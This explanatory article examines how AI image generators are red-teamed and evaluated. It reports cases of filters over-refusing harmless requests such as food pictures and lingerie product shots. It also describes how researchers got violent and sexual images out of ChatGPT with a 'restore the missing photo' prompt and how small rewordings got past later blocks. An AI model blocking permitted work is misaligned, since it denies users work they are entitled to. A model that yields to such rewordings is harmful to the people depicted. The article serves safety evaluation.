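Finally, the developers keep the cases as a regression test, a fixed set they run again after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. The set should include permitted requests that resemble the attacks. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by blocking the whole subject.

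A regression test becomes a worse measure of general safety as developers use it, because they fix the faults it covers. To guard against this, Google withholds the prompts for some safety tests from Gemini's developers and gives them only the broad findings, according to its technical reports on the model.

### What experts, the public and automation find

Experts can recognise harms that other testers would overlook. Few people can tell a working method for producing a toxin from nonsense that looks like one. Experts can also find new kinds of attack, such as the harmless substitute words that got past DALL-E 3's checks. But they are expensive, and each knows only a few subjects well.

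For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) built a simple website connected to several image models and invited the public to find prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful pictures. The first round collected over 10,000 pairs of prompts and images, and people labelled about 1,500 of them in detail. Of the images that people considered harmful, automatic classifiers had marked 14% as safe.

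A large and varied public can find harms that take local knowledge to recognise, such as a gesture that is insulting in only one country. But volunteers test whatever interests them, so coverage is uneven. Organisers can calculate a failure rate only if they record unsuccessful prompts as well as successful ones. And a company can't reasonably ask volunteers to seek out the worst images, some of which are illegal even for professionals to make.

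Automated red teaming is much cheaper per attempt than human testing. A language model takes one rule from the written policy, such as a ban on graphic violence, and writes hundreds of requests that would break it in different settings and styles. Another model grades the resulting images. This method covers dull parts of the policy that human testers might skip, and developers can repeat it after every update.

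Test requests written by a language model may not resemble those of people who misuse the product. GPT-4's test requests for DALL-E 3, for instance, lacked some wordings that real users had found for getting images of public figures. Tests written from a policy also miss whatever the policy leaves out. If a policy bans only pornography, the tests may never include a request to put a stranger in a bikini, the kind of request that started the Grok scandal.

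Google combines several of these methods. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro Image (2025) lists evaluations during training, red teaming by specialist teams, automated red teaming and a safety review before release, but this list doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded.

Developers who use two methods can also estimate roughly how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose experts find 40 weaknesses and an automated search finds 30, with 10 on both lists. The search found a quarter of the weaknesses the experts found. If it found a quarter of all weaknesses, there are about 120 in total, and the two methods together have found 60. The true total is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy cases first, which inflates the overlap.

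### The two layers of Images 2.0

For Images 2.0, OpenAI published separate results for its prompt-layer and image-layer checks. It used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images in every category of harm it tracks. A model graded each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In the standard "instant" mode, 685 of the 3,112 images (22.0%) violated the policy.

OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each layer would have caught. The prompt layer caught 529 (77.2%) and the image layer 598 (87.3%). Sixty were caught by the prompt layer alone, and the other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

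| | Image layer caught | Image layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

Together the layers caught 658 images, or 96.1%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

$$\frac{156}{685} \times \frac{87}{685} \approx 0.029$$

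If the two layers' misses were independent, both would miss about 20 images, for a combined recall of 97.1%. Both actually missed 27, about a third more. The image layer caught 88.7% of the images whose prompts the prompt layer had caught, but only 82.7% of those whose prompts it had missed.

So some requests may be hard for both layers. This is plausible because OpenAI built both to enforce the same policy, and its safety reasoning model checks prompts as well as finished pictures. But seven extra images are weak evidence, since a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 even if the layers were independent.

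The gap could also arise without any shared blind spot, because the test mixed easy and hard categories. Suppose half the images are easy and each layer misses 5% of them, while half are hard and each layer misses 25%. Each layer then misses 15% overall, so if their misses were independent across the whole test, both layers would miss the same image 2.25% of the time. But if their misses are independent only within each half, both layers miss 0.25% of the easy images and 6.25% of the hard ones, or 3.25% overall. Separate results for each category would help distinguish the two explanations.

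In either case, multiplying the two average miss rates makes the system look safer than it is, especially against someone who deliberately chooses the hard kind of request.

OpenAI also reported that 99.1% of the outputs were safe. This figure includes the 2,427 images that broke no rule, so it partly reflects how often the hostile prompts failed to get a forbidden picture out of the image model. The 96.1% is a better measure of the checks.

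Both figures depend on the grading model. If it misses the same kinds of images as the checks, a forbidden picture can get past all of them and count as safe. If the grader missed 14% of the violating images, as the classifiers in *Adversarial Nibbler* did, there would be about 797 violating images, not 685. The system would show about 1.0% unsafe images instead of 0.9% if the checks caught the extra ones at the usual rate, and about 4.5% if they missed all of them. The 14% comes from older classifiers, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to have people check a sample of the images that the grader passes.

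### How safe completion changed the results

OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn hostile requests into permitted ones. Someone who asks for a gory photograph of a murder might get a picture of a house behind police tape. The model produced so few forbidden images on its first run through the 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
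|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed per 1,000 images generated | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Safe completion prevented most of the forbidden images, but the checks caught a smaller share of those that remained, with recall dropping from 96.1% to 87.5%. This is probably because the same requests are easy for both the thinking model and the prompt layer to recognise. If a request is openly violent, the thinking model alters it, so there is no forbidden image for the checks to catch. The forbidden images that remain tend to come from requests whose harm is harder to see, so the lower recall doesn't mean that the checks got worse.

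Safe completion added much less protection than the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% suggests. Per 1,000 images generated, the system would have shown 8.7 forbidden images in instant mode and 8.4 in thinking mode. If the checks had still caught 96.1% in thinking mode, the system would have shown only about 2.6. The checks would probably have blocked most of the images that safe completion prevented.

With so few missed images, the true difference between the modes could be about four per 1,000 in either direction. The uncertainty is probably greater, because repeated runs of one prompt are less informative than new prompts. Some prompts must also have counted more than others, since 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112.

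The thinking-mode results also weaken the case that the two layers share a blind spot. Fifty-eight images got past both layers, and about 56 would have if the layers had failed independently. Perhaps the thinking model had already dealt with most of the easy requests, leaving a more uniform set of hard ones.

Safe completion still has advantages that these figures don't measure. A user with an innocent purpose may prefer an altered picture to a refusal. Safe completion also reduces reliance on the later checks, which is useful if one of them fails. OpenAI's safety document for its text models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has one section on the technique and another on attacks spread over several messages. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no separate results for such attacks, although people often edit a picture in several steps.

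### Images 2.5 and the problem of small numbers

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published results for two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. It tested both versions and Images 2.0 on the same hostile prompts.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

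Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but neither new version's improvement on this measure was statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the old model showed an unsafe picture, and $c$ the number on which only the new one did. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the chance that $b+c$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$. OpenAI treated a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

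OpenAI didn't state how many prompts it used, but the percentages fit the April test's 3,112 prompts, which would mean 51 unsafe pictures for Images 2.0 and 34 for Sunburst. If these inferred counts are right, at most about ten prompts produced an unsafe picture with both models, because a larger overlap would have made the difference between the models statistically significant. A regression test containing only the old model's failures would therefore have missed most of the new model's. Some of the difference in which prompts failed may be chance, since a model can fail on a prompt once and pass the next time.

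The evidence that the image models themselves improved is stronger. Both new versions produced significantly more safe pictures than Images 2.0, and the system had to block fewer requests. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three could have looked significant by chance. Twelve were significant, though these results aren't independent, because blocks usually fall when the number of safe pictures rises.

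Scores from different cards are much harder to compare. In April, OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 would have shown 0.87% unsafe pictures in instant mode. In September, it gave the same model's rate as 1.64%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the safeguards or the mode it tested. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the April figure would suggest that the new model was worse, but the direct comparison suggests it was better.

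The results also differ greatly between kinds of harm, which the average does not show. The last column below gives the number of unsafe pictures shown, divided by the number of requests that ended in either a block or an unsafe picture.

| Category (Sunburst) | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of blocks and unsafe pictures that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
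| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

For sexual content, the system depended almost entirely on blocking. Only about one hostile request in ten led to a safe picture, but very few forbidden pictures got through. For wrongdoing, the image model usually produced something harmless, but when it didn't, the checks were far less reliable. A forged certificate can look ordinary, which makes it harder to spot than nudity. Wrongdoing was also the only category in which both new versions did worse than Images 2.0, which showed 2.45% unsafe pictures. OpenAI noted that its minor regressions were not statistically significant.

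### What zero failures means

Sunburst and Flare showed no unsafe pictures in the extremism category, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts in this category either, but all the percentages fit a set of 39. For example, 33 out of 39 is 84.6%, and 1 out of 39 is 2.56%. If the set did have 39 prompts, the improvement amounts to one prompt.

A test of 39 prompts can easily miss a real weakness. If a system fails on a share $p$ of requests like those in the test, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in 39 is $(1-p)^{39}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

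$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/39} \approx 0.074$$

If OpenAI tested 39 extremism prompts and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7.4%, at 95% confidence. The reported percentages would also fit a multiple of 39, such as 78, which would lower that limit to 3.8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, OpenAI would need almost 3,000 extremism prompts without a failure, nearly as many as it seems to have used for all the categories together.

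Even 3,000 successes would establish a low rate only for requests like those in the test, and a propagandist can keep trying others.

### Images 2.6 and moving pictures

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists the system card. According to Arab 48, OpenAI tested the new versions of Sunburst and Flare on 3,077 difficult prompts. In 1.72% of cases, Sunburst produced violating images that the safeguards did not stop. The rate for Flare was 2.14%.

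These rates are more than 50% higher than those in the September card, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall between the new versions and their 2.5 counterparts. The 2.5 models therefore probably did worse on this test than on the one in September. The score for Images 2.0 had similarly changed between cards. OpenAI cautioned that the results don't measure how often violating content reaches real users.

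Animated GIFs, which Images 2.6 introduced, make testing harder. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) explains that the model draws a sequence of frames, called a sprite sheet, and loops them into an animation. Checking the whole sheet at once would reveal more than checking each frame separately, but someone still has to judge how the frames look in motion. Users can also change the playback speed and edit single frames. Testers need to recheck the animation after each edit, because a small change to one frame could alter the meaning of the whole sequence.

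### What the missing over-refusal score leaves open

In March 2025 OpenAI published scores for both under-blocking and over-refusal, which showed that a stricter system refused more harmless requests. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no over-refusal score, so readers can't tell whether a guardrail has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just stricter.

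In the September results, the system blocked a smaller share of hostile requests than before, which is weak evidence that OpenAI hadn't simply tightened its checks. But the share may have fallen only because the image models produced fewer forbidden pictures. The safeguards could still have become stricter towards harmless requests, which a test made entirely of hostile prompts wouldn't detect.

It is also unclear how OpenAI counted harmless pictures that the checks blocked by mistake. OpenAI put every result into one of three groups: safe picture, unsafe picture blocked, or unsafe picture shown. If a hostile prompt produced a harmless picture and the system blocked it, the result doesn't properly fit any group, and readers can't separate such cases from the rest.

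Small changes in over-refusal matter at OpenAI's scale. At 4 billion images a week, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean about 4 million more wrong refusals a week, if each image counts as one request. Whether the fall in unsafe pictures from 1.64% to 1.09% justifies such an increase depends on how often users make hostile requests, which OpenAI's test wasn't designed to measure.

An ordinary over-refusal score could miss cases where safe completion gives an innocent user an altered picture they didn't want. To measure this, testers would have to send permitted requests that resemble hostile ones, then have people judge whether each picture still shows what the prompt described.

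Users' complaints show that wrong refusals happen, but not how often. One post on OpenAI's forum is titled *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, and the flagged pictures included burgers, fries and a map. But these were one developer's images in one app. ChatGPT had already generated them before the app's image picker withheld them, so the fault may lie in the picker. If so, it would not affect most people who use the image generator.

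Some complaints are also hard to classify. In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, on Google's developer forum, Katje described repeated failures to get a character sheet showing a woman from four sides. Katje had told the model that all the characters were fictional, but the picture came from a photograph of a friend that had been transformed several times. Katje considered the result a completely different person. To count this case as an over-refusal, a tester would first have to decide how much a photograph must change before it no longer depicts its subject.

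## June to December 2026: Requests the tests had missed, and repairs after release

By June 2026, people on X were sharing a joke prompt that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photograph when none was attached. The sensible reply was to ask for the photograph, but ChatGPT sometimes invented a picture instead, and some of these pictures were frightening.

For Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, a writer tried the request both with no file attached and with a blank white picture. With no file, ChatGPT kept replying that there was no image, even when the writer insisted that there was, but it invented a scene when given the blank picture. Google's Gemini returned the blank picture unchanged, which is reasonable, but drew random images when it had no file. Most of these were harmless, though one seemed close to illegal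 and the site chose not to publish it. Testing only one version of the request would have missed the fault in one of the two products.

Mindgard, a British company that red-teams AI systems, then altered the joke prompt slightly. The new version still didn't specify what the picture should show, according to a BBC story that Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. ChatGPT produced pictures of a dead young woman covered in blood and of a frightened woman tied up and gagged in a bare room, as well as pictures with nudity. All the people were invented adults. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, said the images had left him "shaken, and in tears".

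### Why the checks didn't stop it

People often forget attachments, but uploads can also fail. MacRumors' *ChatGPT is Down for Images and Files* (2026) reported that during an outage in September 2026, OpenAI warned on its status page that some file uploads were failing. A user could have attached a photograph to a request and had the request arrive without it.

The request was easy to foresee, but it was probably still out of distribution for the guardrail. OpenAI had tested Images 2.0 in April with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and people who test photo editing normally attach a photograph.

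A check on the text alone has no reason to block "Restore the attached photo", since someone might type the same words to repair a creased picture of their grandparents. OpenAI's check on the photograph and instruction together can't help either, because no photograph is attached.

With no photograph attached, the image model has to generate the whole picture. A prompt such as "a doctor examining a patient" rules out most possible pictures, including most violent ones, but a request to restore a missing photograph rules out very little, and the word "restore" may suggest something old, damaged or gloomy. This is a guess, though it fits Nightingale's view that the pictures reflect the model's training data.

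The image-layer check should recognise a bloodied corpse whatever the user typed. In OpenAI's April test, however, it missed 17% of the forbidden pictures whose prompts had passed the prompt layer, while the two layers together missed 4% of all forbidden pictures. A forbidden picture is therefore much more likely to get through when its prompt looks innocent than the combined score suggests.

OpenAI's written rules may also have made the picture harder to judge, because they allow extreme gore in historical, news and artistic contexts, among others. A request to restore a photograph could make a gruesome picture look like a historical one. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this affected its monitor's decision.

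### Asking for the file or blocking the phrase

Blocking the phrase would be the quickest repair, but it would mostly affect people with family pictures, because nearly everyone who asks ChatGPT to restore an attached photo has attached one. It would also miss requests to sharpen or colour a photo that was never attached.

A better rule is to ask for the file whenever a request depends on one that isn't in the conversation. The system can check for a file without guessing at anyone's intentions. The rule covers every wording that the chat model understands as referring to an attachment, and it delays a person who forgot the photograph by only a few seconds.

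Developers can test this rule fairly thoroughly with only 50 cases, by combining ten common editing tasks with five file conditions (present, missing, blank, unreadable or attached earlier in the conversation). The tests should also include prompts that tell the assistant not to ask questions, as the joke prompt apparently did. That instruction is reasonable when the user wants the system to choose a background colour, but the system can't restore a missing photograph without asking for it.

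OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The Indian Express reported that the company attributed part of the problem to prompts that mentioned an image the user hadn't uploaded, and that it was working on having ChatGPT ask for it.

OpenAI's other repairs were less convincing. Mindgard alerted the company in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted the company, it announced additional safeguards "against this type of prompt", but the researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing pictures. OpenAI also said it had fixed a fault that had earlier allowed real people's faces to be put into nude images, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image made another way.

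The two accounts are compatible. Capital FM's story gives no success rate from either side, so the new safeguards may have stopped most of these pictures but still failed against users who reworded their requests. OpenAI said it was continuing to add protections.

Asking for the file also does not work when a user leaves the subject open without mentioning an attachment, for example by asking for a surprise. The model then has just as much to invent. Only a check that recognises such content in the finished picture, or a model less likely to draw it, would help.

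### Other gaps that outsiders found

Rules written for one kind of output can fail to cover another. Researchers showed OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image pairs of computer-made faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, according to Digital Trends' *AI can’t tell if you’re gay or straight*. Both models declined more than 90% of the time. But when asked to edit a person to look gay or straight, OpenAI's model complied over 70% of the time and Google's over 99%. Another AI system then identified the intended orientation in 83% to 88% of cases, so the edits evidently followed recognisable stereotypes.

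Whether compliance was a mistake depends on the specification. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on changing people's features in 2025. But both models also complied more than 97% of the time when asked to make people look as though they did or didn't have criminal records, which a model probably can't do without relying on a stereotype. A developer who had tested only written answers would have missed this compliance.

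Prompt rewriting had caused an odder mistake, which researchers documented long after it began. For a study of 4,800 pictures, they asked DALL-E 3 for images of farms, and GPT-4 rewrote every plain request for "a dairy farm" into a scene of grazing cows. DALL-E 3 drew dairy farms as green pasture 94% of the time, even when asked what most farms look like, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*. In the United States, fewer than 3% of lactating cows live mainly on pasture.

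When the researchers suppressed the prompt rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors, and pasture appeared in only 4% of the American ones. The image model could draw modern farms, but the rewriter had kept changing prompts to describe something else. OpenAI had introduced rewriting partly to make pictures of people fairer and more varied, and presumably nobody tested how it affected pictures of cows. By the time the press reported the study in November 2026, ChatGPT had used newer image generators by default for over a year.

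A new model can also do worse than its predecessor on kinds of request that developers already test. According to EURweb, the security company White Circle reported in October 2026 that attempts to get forbidden nude images succeeded more often against newer models. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 7.8% for OpenAI's models and from 9.5% to 20.7% for Google's. The cause is unknown. White Circle's guesses are that more capable models are better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put capabilities ahead of safeguards, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a German-language report that draws on Ars Technica.

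### Judging harm and changing the picture as it forms

One way to defend against requests that nobody listed in advance is to judge how much harm a picture is likely to do. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had studied how harm arises in its products and shifted its evaluations from matching categories to assessing the real risk of a harmful output. This should help with pictures that fit no category well, and with harmless ones that superficially resemble forbidden ones.

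The best available evidence is the "other" category in OpenAI's tests, which includes fabricated pictures of real people, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 2.08% of these prompts, against 1.64% for Images 2.5 Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare. Neither improvement was statistically significant, and OpenAI had changed the image models too, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of this change.

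Ordinary users find it hard to predict refusals based on a model's estimate of harm, because they can't look up that estimate as they could a written rule about swastikas. When a prompt is refused, they may not know what to change. A post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, describes a baffling set of refusals. Since 15 July 2026, the user had been able to get a smiling woman on a white background but not a smiling woman holding a notebook or a farmer in a wheat field. This is one person's account, and Google's filter may not work by estimating harm at all.

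Another approach is to alter the picture while the model is making it. Many image models turn the prompt into embeddings, one for each word or part of a word, and then produce a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, intervene at both stages. They trained a classifier to tell seven kinds of unsafe prompt apart, which gave them a direction $w_c$ among the embeddings for each kind $c$. Their system subtracts the part of the prompt $X$ that lies along those directions:

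$$X' = X - \lambda \sum_c (Xw_c)w_c^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. The system then moves the prompt's embedding further from the unsafe examples, using the average difference between pairs such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". It caps the total change at 10% of the original embedding's size, so the prompt keeps most of its meaning.

Some requests imply a forbidden picture without a word for it. "A woman, renaissance style, art" may well produce a nude. The system therefore also examines the model's internal features $h$ as the picture forms. If $v_c$ is the direction in which unsafe pictures of kind $c$ differ from safe ones, it calculates

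$$\tilde h = h - \sum_c \max(0,\ \beta\, h \cdot v_c)\, v_c$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 2. With a single unsafe direction, a feature of strength $a$ along it becomes $a - 2a = -a$, so the system reverses the unsafe tendency instead of cancelling it. Features that already point away from the unsafe direction don't change.

This second step might have helped with the missing photograph, since it doesn't depend on finding anything wrong with the words. The method can handle wording that isn't on a list, but its directions still come from a list of seven harms, so it may not catch other kinds of harm.

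Tan and colleagues report that it prevented 94.43% of the unsafe images in their sexual-content tests and 88.56% across the seven categories, which leaves about 11 in every 100 in the wider test. They ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, so the results may not carry over to current commercial systems. Picture quality held up on 3,000 harmless captions, but these describe everyday scenes, which are less likely to be affected than an anatomy lesson or a Renaissance painting. An art student who wanted a nude might get a clothed figure with no explanation, a problem that safe completion can also cause.

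### Questions, limited launches, monitoring and marks

Asking the user to clarify works best when the request is incomplete or has two likely meanings. It works much less well against hostile users, who can lie. The evidence is also limited. ChatGPT pointed out the missing file in Android Authority's attempts, but OpenAI hasn't published how often it does so. One question is little trouble, but frequent questions would make it tedious to get a simple drawing, and some apps built on an API have no way to ask.

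Limiting a feature at launch can help even with requests that nobody has imagined, because fewer people can make them or the system can do less in response. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* quotes OpenAI's statement at the March 2025 launch that it had "heightened restrictions" on pictures of real people, especially for nudity and graphic violence, and would adjust its policies as it learned how people used the model. Early trials have also found faults, such as DALL-E 3 drawing celebrities in 2023 when the prompt hadn't named them.

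Before releasing Images 2.6, OpenAI gave early access to the photo editor Picsart and the content platforms fal and Higgsfield, according to Mediasat. Companies like these can show whether animated GIFs are useful and reliable, but they have little reason to try the requests a harasser would make, so they are less likely to find the faults those requests would expose. OpenAI then released the model on every plan worldwide, with extra restrictions on GIFs.

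Content limits can also block honest users' requests, as Midjourney's banned words did. In a forum post titled *Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that Google's image model kept blocking neutral product pictures.

Account monitoring helps when the harm appears only over many requests, or when someone keeps rewording a refused one. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring, but its September safety document doesn't count account suspensions or mistakes, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works. Monitoring also means the company reviews what people make in private, and a novelist or a security researcher may look suspicious.

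Providers have good reason to watch for misuse where people make the pictures, because the pictures may never appear in public. A Google study from July 2026 found that people share much non-consensual AI-generated sexual material through direct messages or keep it in private cloud storage, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026). Among those who admitted making AI nudes, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. People with such casual motives might give up after one refusal, so even an imperfect block could prevent much harm.

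Provenance marks help identify AI-made pictures after they leave the system. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks help against any fake that depends on being mistaken for real, including kinds that nobody predicted. They would do nothing for the person who asked for a restored photograph and got a corpse, and little for a woman in a fake nude, who is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem, and taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. The marks cause ordinary users very little trouble, though software may label a real family photograph as AI-made after someone restores it.

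### Who pays for learning from release

A large number of users will try things that testers don't, which is part of the case for releasing a product, watching how people use it and repairing the faults. Images 2.0 came out on 21 April 2026, and Mindgard had reported the missing-photo problem by the end of May. OpenAI had credited lessons from DALL-E and its video generator Sora when it launched GPT-4o's image generator.

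Waiting for a faultless system could also mean waiting forever. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system they tested. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that the companies' task was "mountainous" and called it a game of cat and mouse, because methods of attack improve along with the protections.

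Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, complained that the laboratories building AI systems also test them, publish the results and set the standards. He wants governments to require independent evaluations, Infobae reports. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test new models thoroughly before release. In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 AI-generated images that count as child sexual abuse material under British law, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Watson. The count doesn't separate images made with hosted services from those made with downloaded models, which a company can't repair after release.

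The missing-photo case gives some support to both sides. Public use revealed the fault, but learning from release only works if someone acts on the reports, and OpenAI's clearest response came after a broadcaster contacted the company. OpenAI also could have found the basic fault earlier, since a tester who forgot to attach a file would have exposed it.

The argument for release is stronger when the user is the main person affected and the damage is easy to repair. Someone who gets green pasture instead of a cattle shed can complain or use another picture, though the farm study suggests that users may not notice a pleasant mistake. The argument is much weaker for edits of other people's photographs. Grok's successive restrictions came after thousands of women had appeared in sexualised pictures, and later filters could not undo that.

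Companies can learn some of this without releasing a working product. In a report published in July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics described image-editing tools it had put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tools recorded requests but never produced a picture. They received over 1,000 prompts and uploads in seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests tried to undress someone. Nearly 7% of the undressing requests involved children, or about 40 requests if the tools received close to 1,000 in all.

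People looking for editing tools on Hugging Face may be very different from ChatGPT's users, so the percentages don't predict what a mainstream product would receive. The method also collects photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Still, the method showed what some users wanted before they could get it, and a company could use a similar one on a small share of its own users.

Independent tests would help too, partly because their results can differ from a developer's own. In OpenAI's September test, Images 2.5 Flare showed unsafe pictures for 1.04% of sexual prompts, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0, but White Circle found the newer model more vulnerable. OpenAI's published percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean only two unsafe pictures against four. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas White Circle's method searches for new ones.

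White Circle and Mindgard both work in AI security and could gain from a law that required outside testing, which is a reason to check their results rather than dismiss them. Checking is currently difficult because, as White Circle's Dmitrii Kharlapenko pointed out, the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring these weaknesses. A testing law would have to define a failure, specify how hard testers should try and set an acceptable failure rate. It would also have to require tests of dull requests, such as a dairy farm or a photograph that failed to upload, which a company paid to find attacks has little reason to try.
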